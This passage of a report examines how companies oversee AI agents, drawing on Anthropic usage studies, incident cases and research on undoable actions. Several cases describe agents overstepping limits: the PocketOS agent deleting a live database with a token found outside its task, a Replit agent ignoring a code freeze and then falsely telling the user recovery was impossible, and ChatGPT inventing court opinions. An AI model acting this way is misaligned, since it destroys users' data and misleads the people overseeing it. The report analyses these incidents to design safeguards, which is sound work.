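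The finance figure is the most informative for the invoice job, because a missing delivery note does not make a program crash. Output per person also rose in accounts payable, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Wilmers and colleagues measured that output by counting invoices processed, which does not show how many the clerks paid wrongly.

*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spend 80 per cent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein objects that they never discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, and an agent that waits for an answer it needs is behaving well. A company that treats waiting as waste will be tempted to remove approval steps, including the ones that catch expensive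 mistakes.

Employees are also putting more effort into managing agents. The share of Claude sessions devoted to "meta-work", such as planning for other agents, reviewing them or building displays to monitor them, rose from 10 to 22 per cent. Some staff have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and some write performance reviews of their agents. The 22 per cent comes from an automatic classification of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, wrongly gives it as a share of employees' time. An employee who spends half the week in Claude sessions might spend about a tenth of the week managing agents.

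### How often people undo agents' work

Besides reading work, people can judge it by waiting and counting how much of it they later have to undo. Software records make this possible because they preserve every change and its author.

Wilmers and colleagues compared code that a person had an agent write with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the software. They measured how much of each was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed while fixing a bug, and how often the change was explicitly reversed. They found no difference between agents and people in rates of deletion or reversal.

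Comparing each engineer with themselves is a good design because it means the results can't be explained by careful engineers using agents more. But the tasks may still differ. The engineers in the 2025 survey gave Claude simpler, more self-contained work. If they still do, equal reversal rates mean that agents do about as well on easy code as people do on hard code. The measure also counts only faults that someone noticed within three months.

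The number of faulty changes can rise sharply even when the fault rate stays the same. Engineers at Anthropic now make about five times as many code changes as in December 2025. If an engineer used to make 100 changes a month and had to reverse three, at the same rate they would now have to reverse 15. Each reversal takes time, and other people's work may already depend on the faulty change.

Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests that reviewers are absorbing some of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 companies to compare companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After companies adopted agents, code reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The companies' output of finished software rose less than the amount of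 code did.

These findings are consistent if reviewers catch the extra faults before the code goes into use, because Anthropic counted only reversals made after that point. In that case, agent code is as durable as human code because people spend more time reviewing it, and a company that used agents without the extra review could not count on the same durability. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies cover different companies.

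Anthropic is also handing over part of the review. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes how the Claude Code team works now that Claude writes roughly 90 per cent of the tool's code. The team says nobody keeps the whole program in mind. One proposed change went through more than 50 rounds of review in a single night, a pace that only software can keep up. Repeated automated review may well remove many faults, but 50 rounds by similar models are worth much less than 50 independent opinions. It is also hard to tell what all the reviews have missed if nobody understands the whole program.

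### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using AI agents makes people less effective at overseeing them. If they are right, a company cannot count on human oversight as a fixed safeguard against a more capable agent. A review that works in the first month might be a formality by the twelfth.

Approval fatigue could wear down people's attention. A clerk who approves 200 requests a day and finds nothing wrong for a week has good reason to look less closely the next week. People often can't tell from the requests which ones need a closer look. One engineer in the study by Wilmers and colleagues compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would with a bleeding finger. If every request looks equally urgent, a tired person will probably treat them all as minor.

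Anthropic's usage study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, offers a partial test of the argument that people stop paying attention as they gain experience with AI. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. People who had stopped paying attention would interrupt less, so the simplest version of the argument does not fit these users. They seem to have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

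It is less clear whether experienced users supervise better. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they have little need to interrupt. Without approval prompts, they can object only by interrupting, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if people were watching less closely. Settling this would require counting refusals and interruptions together. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs. If their turns contained twice as many actions as new users' turns, they would interrupt about 4.5 times in the amount of work that new users do in 100 turns, slightly less often than new users do.

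The comparison is also between different people. Those who found the agent frustrating may have stopped using it before they became experienced, and those who continued may have been more watchful from the start. Users also don't always interrupt because they have caught an error. Sometimes they want to add information or have changed their minds.

Watching an agent and interrupting it works well for programming, where the user can see the agent's steps as they happen and a mistake in a file is usually easy to undo. It works less well for invoices, because a finance manager with 400 finished memos has no stream of actions to watch, and interrupting an agent after it has released a payment does not bring the money back. A company whose agent sends payments or emails can therefore take little reassurance from the finding.

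Irreversible actions are rare, at 0.8 per cent of the total in the same study. If they are spread evenly, an agent that takes 20 actions has about a 15 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. Their rarity also makes asking a person to approve every action a poor defence. A person who approves 1,000 actions will see eight that cannot be undone among 992 that can. If the agent asks only about those eight, the person has few enough requests to read properly, provided someone has sorted the actions correctly beforehand.

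The evidence on overseers' attention is mixed, and the results depend on how the company arranges the requests. Even alert overseers can lose the skill to judge what they see, and usage logs cannot measure that loss.

### Skill, and the people who would have acquired it

Some of Anthropic's engineers were already worried in 2025 about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. One remarked that with output so easy to produce, it becomes harder "to actually take the time to learn something". Others were more relaxed, or said they were learning faster in fields new to them. Anthropic did not test anybody's ability to find faults, so these accounts don't show whether that ability had declined.

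If skill does decline, it will do so as it becomes more valuable. The economist Peter McCrory, who worked on the 2026 staff study and the client interviews, says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude can assemble an overview of research in minutes, but that the overview's value depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. He adds that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it. Those are also the tasks at which people most need to stay in practice.

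Most people learn to review work by doing it as juniors, and companies are hiring fewer juniors. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, the junior share of new hires in Anthropic's technical departments fell from 27 to 9 per cent, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent. In other departments, the junior share barely changed. About a third of the managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they had hired less because of AI. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work alone than on technical knowledge.

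Anthropic tripled in size within a year. If its technical departments grew at the same rate, a fall in juniors' share from 21 to 14 per cent would still leave about twice as many juniors as before, with more senior colleagues for each of them to learn from. A famous and fast-growing company can also hire experienced people whom other companies have trained. But the pattern extends beyond Anthropic. In the client interviews, two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, although only two had laid anyone off.

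Hochstein concludes that if the whole industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. Any single company can save money by leaving the training to its competitors, so a shortage could happen even if every manager expects it. The shortage would take years to appear, so existing studies can't measure how serious it will be.

The juniors who are hired may also learn less. A senior engineer at Anthropic noticed that "more junior people don't come to me with questions as often", because they ask Claude first. Some of the law firms in the client interviews have responded by having junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together. This takes two people's time, but the junior sees which clauses the senior lawyer questions and why. The arrangement is sensible, but nobody has yet tested whether lawyers who learn by correcting drafts come to judge them as well as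 lawyers who learned by writing them. The finance department could review the disputed invoices in a similar way.

### The vendor's interest in its own data

A company that sells agents has reasons to describe them as powerful and widely used. Axios notes that portraying its technology as revolutionary helps Anthropic attract users and investors. Bot Mutiny reports that when Anthropic's study of its own employment appeared in October 2026, researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind it and its framing, because the company was expected to list its shares as early as November. Anthropic did not respond to the Guardian's request for comment.

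The suspicion applies more to some findings than to others. Investors like figures such as six agent hours for every human hour and five times as many changes to the code. A vendor gains less by publishing that most of its engineers could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, or that its clients' staff complain about AI-written emails, so those findings deserve somewhat more trust. But an unflattering finding can also help sales, because if human attention is the bottleneck, one remedy is to buy more AI to do the reviewing.

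Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because Anthropic released charts and totals without the underlying records. Wilmers and colleagues tried to separate the effect of agents from the company's growth by following 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who did not. The adopters wrote much more code afterwards. But, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, the adopters chose when to start. An engineer might start using agents in the month a large project begins, and the project itself could account for some of the extra code.

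Staff who answer their employer's questions about its main product may be reluctant to criticise it, or may have joined because they believed in it. They also have early access to new models and can talk to the colleagues who built them, which few finance departments can do.

In *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), Anthropic concedes that a handful of AI developers hold most of the data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the developers' own questions. It let three outside research groups design studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected the data and the groups analysed the totals. The groups could choose the questions, but they still depended on Anthropic's measurements.

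The most useful missing figure for deciding how many approvals to ask of a clerk is how often people refuse an agent's requests, broken down by how many requests they have already seen that day. A vendor whose product logs these requests could calculate it, and so could a company that keeps its own log and occasionally adds a request the clerk should refuse.

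## Case reports of what decided the damage

Case reports, unlike usage records, follow a single mistake through to its consequences. In the best-documented ones, either an agent deleted something it should have left alone or someone released a document with invented sources. For each case, we can ask what the assignment was, what the system had access to, where a person should have checked, how people discovered the error, what they recovered, and how much damage it did.

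### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The company's founder, Crane, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. The volume held the live database, and the deletion, which took nine seconds, also removed the backups that the hosting company, Railway, kept in the same place.

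The agent got this power from an access token, a kind of password for software, that it found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway's set-up process made the broadest one the easiest to get. Either way, the agent could do far more damage than anyone at PocketOS realised.

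Two checks should have stopped the deletion. The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced that rule. Railway's website required confirmation and then delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used the API, where deletions took effect immediately.

Crane noticed quickly and contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. The newest backup he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while renters were arriving to collect their cars.

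PocketOS eventually got its data back. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored it within 30 minutes of Railway's chief executive stepping in, as both companies confirm. Railway had off-site copies for disasters such as a fire in a data centre. A message from Crane in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates the news to 27 April, though Leib puts it a day earlier. Accounts of three months of lost bookings are therefore accurate for that Saturday but not for the final outcome. Neither company has published the cost of the disruption.

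The repair took half an hour, but for more than 30 hours Railway could not tell Crane whether it was possible. His post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the publicity may have helped him. Other customers may not get the same help. In *Database Recovery*, a thread on Railway's support forum, persone950 asked for help after someone deleted a live database by mistake. An automated reply said that Railway does not recover data lost through users' own actions. In another thread, *URGENT*, a staff member told a customer on the free plan that Railway had no disaster backups it could restore from in such situations. This seems to contradict Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own.

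### Replit

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose customers build software by describing what they want. A news account quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* says he had spent nine days having the agent build an app around a database of business contacts. He then told it to freeze the code. When he returned, the agent had deleted the records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

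Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without his approval, so he had reason to think he had an approval step. But the freeze was an instruction that the agent could ignore, and the agent could reach the live data while working on the app. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit afterwards began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Replit's chief executive said the company had backups and a one-click restore, and promised Lemkin a refund. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while the Spanish post says Replit recovered it.

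Lemkin therefore mainly lost time and confidence in the product. He told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim that the data was gone. An agent's false reassurance could do more harm than a false alarm, because data can often be restored only for a limited time. Replit's *Data recovery* page now lists seven days of history for live databases on one of its paid plans.

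### Amazon's cost tool

A December 2025 failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, did much less damage. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used, according to a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the matter. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours. The Decoder adds that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally requires.

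Amazon disputes this account and blames misconfigured access controls, which it calls user error. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also denies the newspaper's claim that there was a second incident. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users change that setting.

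Amazon has a commercial reason to blame something other than the agent because, as GeekWire notes, it sells such tools to its cloud customers. GeekWire also notes that the Financial Times had already included the "user error" defence in its original story, but the newspaper's sources are anonymous. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length or address whether the agent deleted anything.

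The two accounts may both be right: someone gave the agent too much access, and the agent used it badly. Amazon can fairly say that tighter access would have prevented the interruption, but that does not mean an engineer with the same access would have deleted the environment.

If the reported deletion took place, the agent made much the same kind of mistake as the agent at PocketOS, but the damage was limited. Amazon says the incident affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Storage and databases kept working. Half a day without a cost report is an inconvenience, but a rental firm needs its bookings to serve the people at its counter.

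AWS has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. In Amazon's retail business, senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to a press report reposted as *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Neither measure has a published result yet.

### Deloitte's references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. Some of the works cited in Deloitte's 237-page report did not exist (Associated Press, 2025).

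In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte described what it had assigned to AI. The employment department had agreed to one use, a tool for analysing the system's code. Just before issuing the report, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations" from a source list they supplied. Completing a citation, unlike formatting one, can mean adding information, so this task gave the AI room to invent details.

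The AI could only change text, and Deloitte trained staff to review all output against the source materials. The letter says that staff did review it and corrected some errors but not all. In October 2025, Deloitte apologised to the department and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if staff read the references but didn't look them up.

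An academic who studies welfare noticed the errors and told a journalist, who contacted the department on 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report. Emails and letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) list two books that their supposed author confirmed she had not written, a journal article that appeared not to exist, and a real article under the wrong title. When Deloitte rechecked the report, it found more mistakes, including some in the shortened court case.

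Deloitte delivered a corrected report on 26 September and said that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The department demanded a refund of the final instalment of A$97,587.11. CFO Dive confirms that Deloitte paid, and puts the original value of the contract at about A$440,000, so the refund was roughly 22 per cent of the contract. Deloitte also paid for a second review under its chief risk officer but has not published it.

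Deloitte's explanation of the errors made matters worse. The firm said to the finance department that it had told its client what had caused them. The client replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references but had never mentioned AI. The demand for repayment cited both the quality of the report and Deloitte's failure to follow its own policy on telling clients about AI.

### Court filings with invented cases

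Lawyers and people representing themselves have made the same kind of mistake many times. In *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, two lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim. The brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. The lawyers should have looked up each case before signing, but instead the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations. According to Charlotin's database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers first stood by the cases and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

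The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalised them for insisting the cases were real as well as for the original error. Later courts have reasoned the same way. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a US appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

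Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, had identified 2,334 cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). With some exceptions, his database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. Most of the cases involve people without a lawyer (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

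Penalties are often modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 recorded a sum of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204. These sums include both fines and the other side's legal fees, but they leave out much of the damage. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who says such filings waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party. It also quotes Charlotin, who says some lawyers lose their credibility but still win because they were right on the merits.

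### Error, access, backup or review

The table uses *Mata* to represent the court filings.

| Case | What the AI could change | Check that failed | Who noticed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The whole hosting account | A written instruction; no confirmation or delay on the route the agent used | The founder, within minutes | All data back after two to three days |
| Replit | The app and its live data | An instruction to freeze | The user, when he returned | Data back; refund promised |
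| Amazon | A customer cost tool in one region | A second approval, reportedly not required | Not public | 13-hour interruption reported |
| Deloitte | Text only | Review against the sources | An outside academic, within seven weeks | Corrected report; A$97,587 repaid |
| *Mata* | Text only | The lawyers' own check | The other side and the court | $5,000 fine |

Every case began with an AI error, if the press account of the Amazon interruption is right. Better models should make such errors rarer, but the errors do little to explain why one company lost a weekend and another lost a cost report for half a day.

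In the deletion cases, most of the difference in damage came from what the agent could access. If PocketOS's token had covered only web addresses, Railway would have refused the agent's request, and the agent would have had to try something else or ask. The agent at Amazon also had too much access, but what it reached was something customers could do without for a few hours. The most damage an agent can do therefore depends on every password it can find, including those unrelated to its task.

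Backups existed in both database cases, although they seemed to be missing at the time. Lemkin did not know that he could restore his, and PocketOS depended on someone at Railway to find and release the right one. The harm grew with each hour they went without the data, so a backup that a company can restore by itself, and has practised restoring, is much more useful than one that a supplier might not produce.

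Backups and limits on access would have made little difference in the document cases, because the AI could only write text, and both Deloitte and the lawyers could correct it afterwards. The mistakes did harm when a person sent the document out, so only a review before then could have prevented it. The managers and doctors in the experiments on drafts read what they were given and still missed errors. The check missing here was much simpler, because anyone can search for a book or a court case and see whether it exists.

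Software can also check citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which an agent built on GPT-5 with access to legal databases caught every non-existent citation. It caught 84 per cent of citations to real cases that did not support the claim, and about 83 per cent of all faulty citations. A firm that ran such a check would have avoided the embarrassment in *Mata*, but might still file a brief that misdescribes a real case.

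In two of the cases, people made things worse by asking the AI about its own mistake. Replit's agent said the data was beyond recovery, and ChatGPT supplied the text of opinions that no judge had written. Crane also asked his agent to explain itself and published its answer as a confession. That answer lists the instructions the agent broke, which is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of why the agent broke them, since a model can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything.

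Unlike an invented reference, a missing database stops work, so Lemkin and Crane found out fast. If the academic had not known the literature on welfare law, Deloitte's report might still be in use with its original footnotes.

### What the cases cannot show about frequency

These failures all became public for reasons that have little to do with how common such failures are. Crane and Lemkin chose to post about theirs. Newspapers reported the Amazon interruption about two months later, through anonymous sources, and it would probably have remained unknown otherwise. Contained mistakes are even less likely to be reported publicly. Deloitte's staff caught some of the AI's errors before publication, but the only public record of this is half a sentence in a letter about the errors they missed.

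The facts also come largely from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers when he wrote his account, Railway wants to keep its customers, and Amazon sells Kiro. The facts they agree on, such as the recovery at PocketOS, are fairly reliable, but their views about who was at fault are much less so.

Charlotin's database is a better source because it covers thousands of cases, but it can't show how often AI use leads to mistakes. It includes only filings that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many other filings used AI without problems. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. More lawyers were using AI over that period, and judges were probably also checking more closely.

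Charlotin's quarterly counts, however, fell during 2026. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November, though the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better models and does not consider invented citations a major problem. In May 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) still reported growth from year to year.

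To measure how often citations are defective, researchers have to examine filings whether or not anyone complained. *A Typology of Typos*, by Sobel, Liu and Park, does this with millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. The abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), reports no spike in invalid case citations. About 6 per cent of citations were defective in every year, including the years before ChatGPT.

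Invented cases do exist, and they can do harm without noticeably changing the overall share of defective citations. In an ordinary year, about 60,000 of every million citations would be defective. A thousand invented cases would raise that share only from 6 to 6.1 per cent, but each one could mislead a judge. Sobel, Liu and Park say that it is very hard to tell AI inventions from human slips on this scale.

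*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in references to works that do not exist, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 in 2025 alone. Checks by journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them. A collection of scandals would have missed almost all of them, because few readers look up a reference and even fewer complain about a false one.

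No comparable count exists for agents that delete data or make wrong payments. A company can start its own by recording every payment someone cancelled, every memo a clerk sent back and every file someone had to restore, including cases that caused no loss. After a year, it would know how often its agents' mistakes were caught in time, which it couldn't learn from any collection of published failures.

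## Safeguards and rules that make mistakes cheap to undo

A person can cancel a payment in time only if a safeguard keeps the money in the company's account long enough. Most of these safeguards are older than AI agents, and a finance manager can set up many of them with accounting software and the bank's controls. Each one limits the damage from only some kinds of failure.

### Safeguards around the invoice agent

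With read-only access, the agent can open invoices, orders and delivery notes but cannot edit or delete them, so it can't damage the records if it misreads something or follows an instruction that an attacker hid in an invoice. It can still write a misleading summary, or leak data if it can also send email. The restriction also fails if the agent finds a password that grants more access, as an agent at PocketOS did, so the agent needs its own account on a machine that holds no other passwords.

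If the agent has to change something, such as the list of suppliers, it can work on a separate copy, and a clerk can then transfer the changes to the live list. This protects the live list from an obvious mistake, even one that wipes out half the entries, but the clerk will still transfer a wrong account number that looks right. The clerk should transfer only the entries that the agent changed, because the rest of the copy may be out of date. If a colleague corrects a supplier's address in the live list on Tuesday and the clerk replaces the whole list with the agent's older copy on Wednesday, the old address comes back.

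A preview lists every change before it takes effect, with the old value beside the new one. It works well against changes on the wrong scale, since a manager who expected 12 edits and sees 1,200 will stop, but one wrong digit among 12 plausible edits is easy to miss. The accounting software should produce the preview, because the agent's own description may leave out a mistaken edit. *POLAR* (2026) proposes a system that also works out how to undo an action, so that a person can inspect the recovery steps before approving the action.

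Limits on the size and number of payments cap the loss from unnoticed errors, but they do not stop errors that stay within the limits. An agent that may pay $500 at a time and $5,000 a day could still pay a misread bill of $11,500 in 23 instalments over three days, so the manager should also limit the total paid to each supplier. The bank or the payment software has to enforce these limits.

The one-day hold stops only the mistakes that someone notices before the payment goes out. It should last one working day, because with a calendar day, Friday's payments would go out on Saturday, when nobody is in the office. It also has to apply to every way the agent can pay, since the delay on deletions in the PocketOS case left out at least one way to delete.

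Backups can restore records that the agent has deleted or corrupted, as long as the agent cannot access the backups. They do not bring back money, and restoring one loses whatever staff have entered since it was made. They also fail if nobody notices the damage before the last clean copy is deleted. If the company keeps 30 days of backups and discovers a ledger 40 days after it was corrupted, every remaining copy contains the corruption.

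A log lets a clerk who has found one wrong payment look for others with the same cause, though it doesn't prevent mistakes. The payment system, not the agent, should write the log. *When Agents Act Unwatched* adds that outsiders should be able to challenge an action without access to the company's tools. A supplier can challenge a payment by telephone if every payment carries a reference number.

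To rehearse a recovery, the company restores a backup to a spare machine, cancels a test payment and times both. Rehearsal exposes problems such as a missing password, an incomplete backup or an outdated bank contact, but it cannot make an irreversible action reversible. The company should also test the agent's limits more than once. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) argues that a single audit can miss the damage agents do, because an agent may behave well in one run and badly in the next.

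### What nobody can take back

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is undoing the action must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

Correcting a note in the company's own ledger can meet all three conditions. A completed payment fails the second, because the company needs the bank or the recipient to return the money. An email that sends one supplier's prices to its competitor fails the third, and deleting it does not help once the competitor has read it. Lost trust is similar. If the agent wrongly accuses a supplier of fraud, the company can apologise, but the supplier may ask for payment in advance from then on.

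Some actions are irreversible even if the company recovers everything it lost. *No Task Fails Every Time* distinguishes damage that the software cannot undo, such as a sent message, from cases where the act itself is the damage. If an agent pays a bill without the required approval from a director, the company has broken its own rule even if it gets the money back.

People may disagree about which actions belong in this group. Waghmare and Sufi sorted actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse. They used AI to help draft ratings for 536 software tools. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools again, also with AI suggestions, 75 got the same class as before and 67 got a stricter one. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. A manager who labels an action "reversible" should therefore write down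 who would reverse it and how.

### From undoing actions to holding them back

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued early on for building undo into the software that runs agents. They argued that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check its code beforehand. A person can safely let the action run before judging it if the system can undo it or has limited the damage it could do.

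GoEX could undo an AI's actions in two ways. The first was to run a reverse action supplied by the AI or a developer, such as deleting a message after posting it. The second was to keep the earlier version of a file, or leave a database change unfinished until the user confirmed it. The second is more dependable because it does not rely on the AI to come up with a correct reverse action. Patil and colleagues also suggested that online services offer previews to agents. They reported no recovery rates. They acknowledged that for some work, such as an audit report, checking the process may be better than checking the result.

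Researchers have tested newer systems by deliberately introducing faults. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) treats a group of steps as one transaction. If the agent has to update the ledger, schedule a payment and email the supplier, Atomix carries out the steps it can reverse and holds the email until the others have succeeded. If the payment fails, it reverses the ledger entry and discards the email.

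The researchers tested this on 500 workflows that should have ended without sending a message.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reversing earlier steps after a failure | 400 |
| Returning to a saved state | 200 |
| Atomix, holding the message | 0 |
| Atomix, with the message in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 messages it should have sent, so Atomix did not achieve its zero by blocking everything. The last row matters most to a manager, because the protection depends on someone classifying the action correctly, and the ratings by Waghmare and Sufi suggest that this is not easy. Atomix also cannot control actions that bypass it.

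In another test, the researchers made 30 per cent of an agent's actions fail during retail customer service tasks. With Atomix, the agent completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving errors behind. It completed 16 by returning to a saved state, and two at most with most other methods. Atomix added only microseconds to each action and needed about 17 lines of code for each tool. The agent used GPT-4.1, an old model, and the fault rate was far higher than a company should expect. The comparison between methods is therefore more informative than the success rates.

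### Paying once, and going back one step

An agent can do harm by trying to recover from a failure. Suppose it pays a bill and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. The agent cannot tell whether the payment went through, and if it tries again, it may pay twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this fault in 12 workflows, including a subscription renewal and a wire transfer. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79 per cent of the runs where the fault was not simulated. The table shows how often they recovered from the fault in workflows they could complete without it.

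| Response to a lost confirmation | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Try again | 21% |
| Try again with a reference number that some receiving systems recognise | 33% |
| Try again with a reference number that every receiving system recognises | 97% |

The models duplicated an action in 58 per cent of runs when they simply tried again, but in none when every receiving system could recognise a repeated request. Nearly all of the improvement came from the receiving systems, since the models were no more capable than before. For the invoice job, the payment software should refuse a second payment for the same supplier and invoice number. Checking the supplier and amount instead would also block a genuine second bill for the same sum.

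Actions that stop halfway are harder to repair. In four workflows where this happened, retrying never worked, and inspecting the situation before retrying worked in only 26 per cent of cases. If an agent stops after changing half of the supplier list, a person should probably take over.

When the earlier state is available, going back one step can use less energy than restarting the task. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026), agents whose tools failed late in a task returned to the start of the interrupted turn and then completed 27 to 29 of 30 goals correctly. One version of this method used about 20 per cent less energy per successful goal than restarting. After early failures, the saving was too small to distinguish from zero. *AgentRewind* (2026) adds a memory of the failed attempt, which should make the agent less likely to repeat it.

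Restoring an earlier version of a file can also erase other people's work. If an agent corrupts the ledger at ten o'clock and a clerk enters 30 invoices before anyone notices, restoring the nine o'clock copy removes those invoices too. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a later edit on behalf of a colleague, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's edit in all eight tests. A method that merged the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line.

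Few studies report recovery rates like these. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, counts 27 that deal with recovery, and none reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost or what it costs. The tests of Atomix and UndoBench also concern technical faults, such as a dropped connection, which the software can detect. If a payment goes through to the wrong supplier, there is no error message, so neither system would reverse it until somebody noticed. No study cited here measures whether companies with these safeguards lose less money.

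### Widening and narrowing permissions

Safeguards limit the damage from mistakes, but a manager also needs a rule for when to relax or tighten them. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) offers a detailed one. Its Human–AI Integration Framework assigns each kind of task to one of four tiers or reserves it for people.

| Tier | What the AI does | How people check | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assisted | Helps a person who does the work | As part of doing it | A clerk writes the memo with the agent's help |
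| 2, supervised | Produces the work | Review everything before it takes effect | The manager signs every memo |
| 3, monitored | Produces the work without prior review of each item | Check a sample afterwards | A clerk checks some of the payments |
| 4, bounded | Works alone within set limits | Handle exceptions and audit now and then | A clerk sees only what the software flags |

The tier depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check it, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done it before. Hospitals use a similar scale for trainees, but HAIF has explicit rules for moving between tiers. A task needs at least three work cycles without a critical error to rise from tier 1 to tier 2, five more to reach tier 3, and another eight to reach tier 4. With two-week cycles, moving from tier 1 to tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. The error rate must also stay below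 a threshold, and the team must have time for the checks that the new tier requires.

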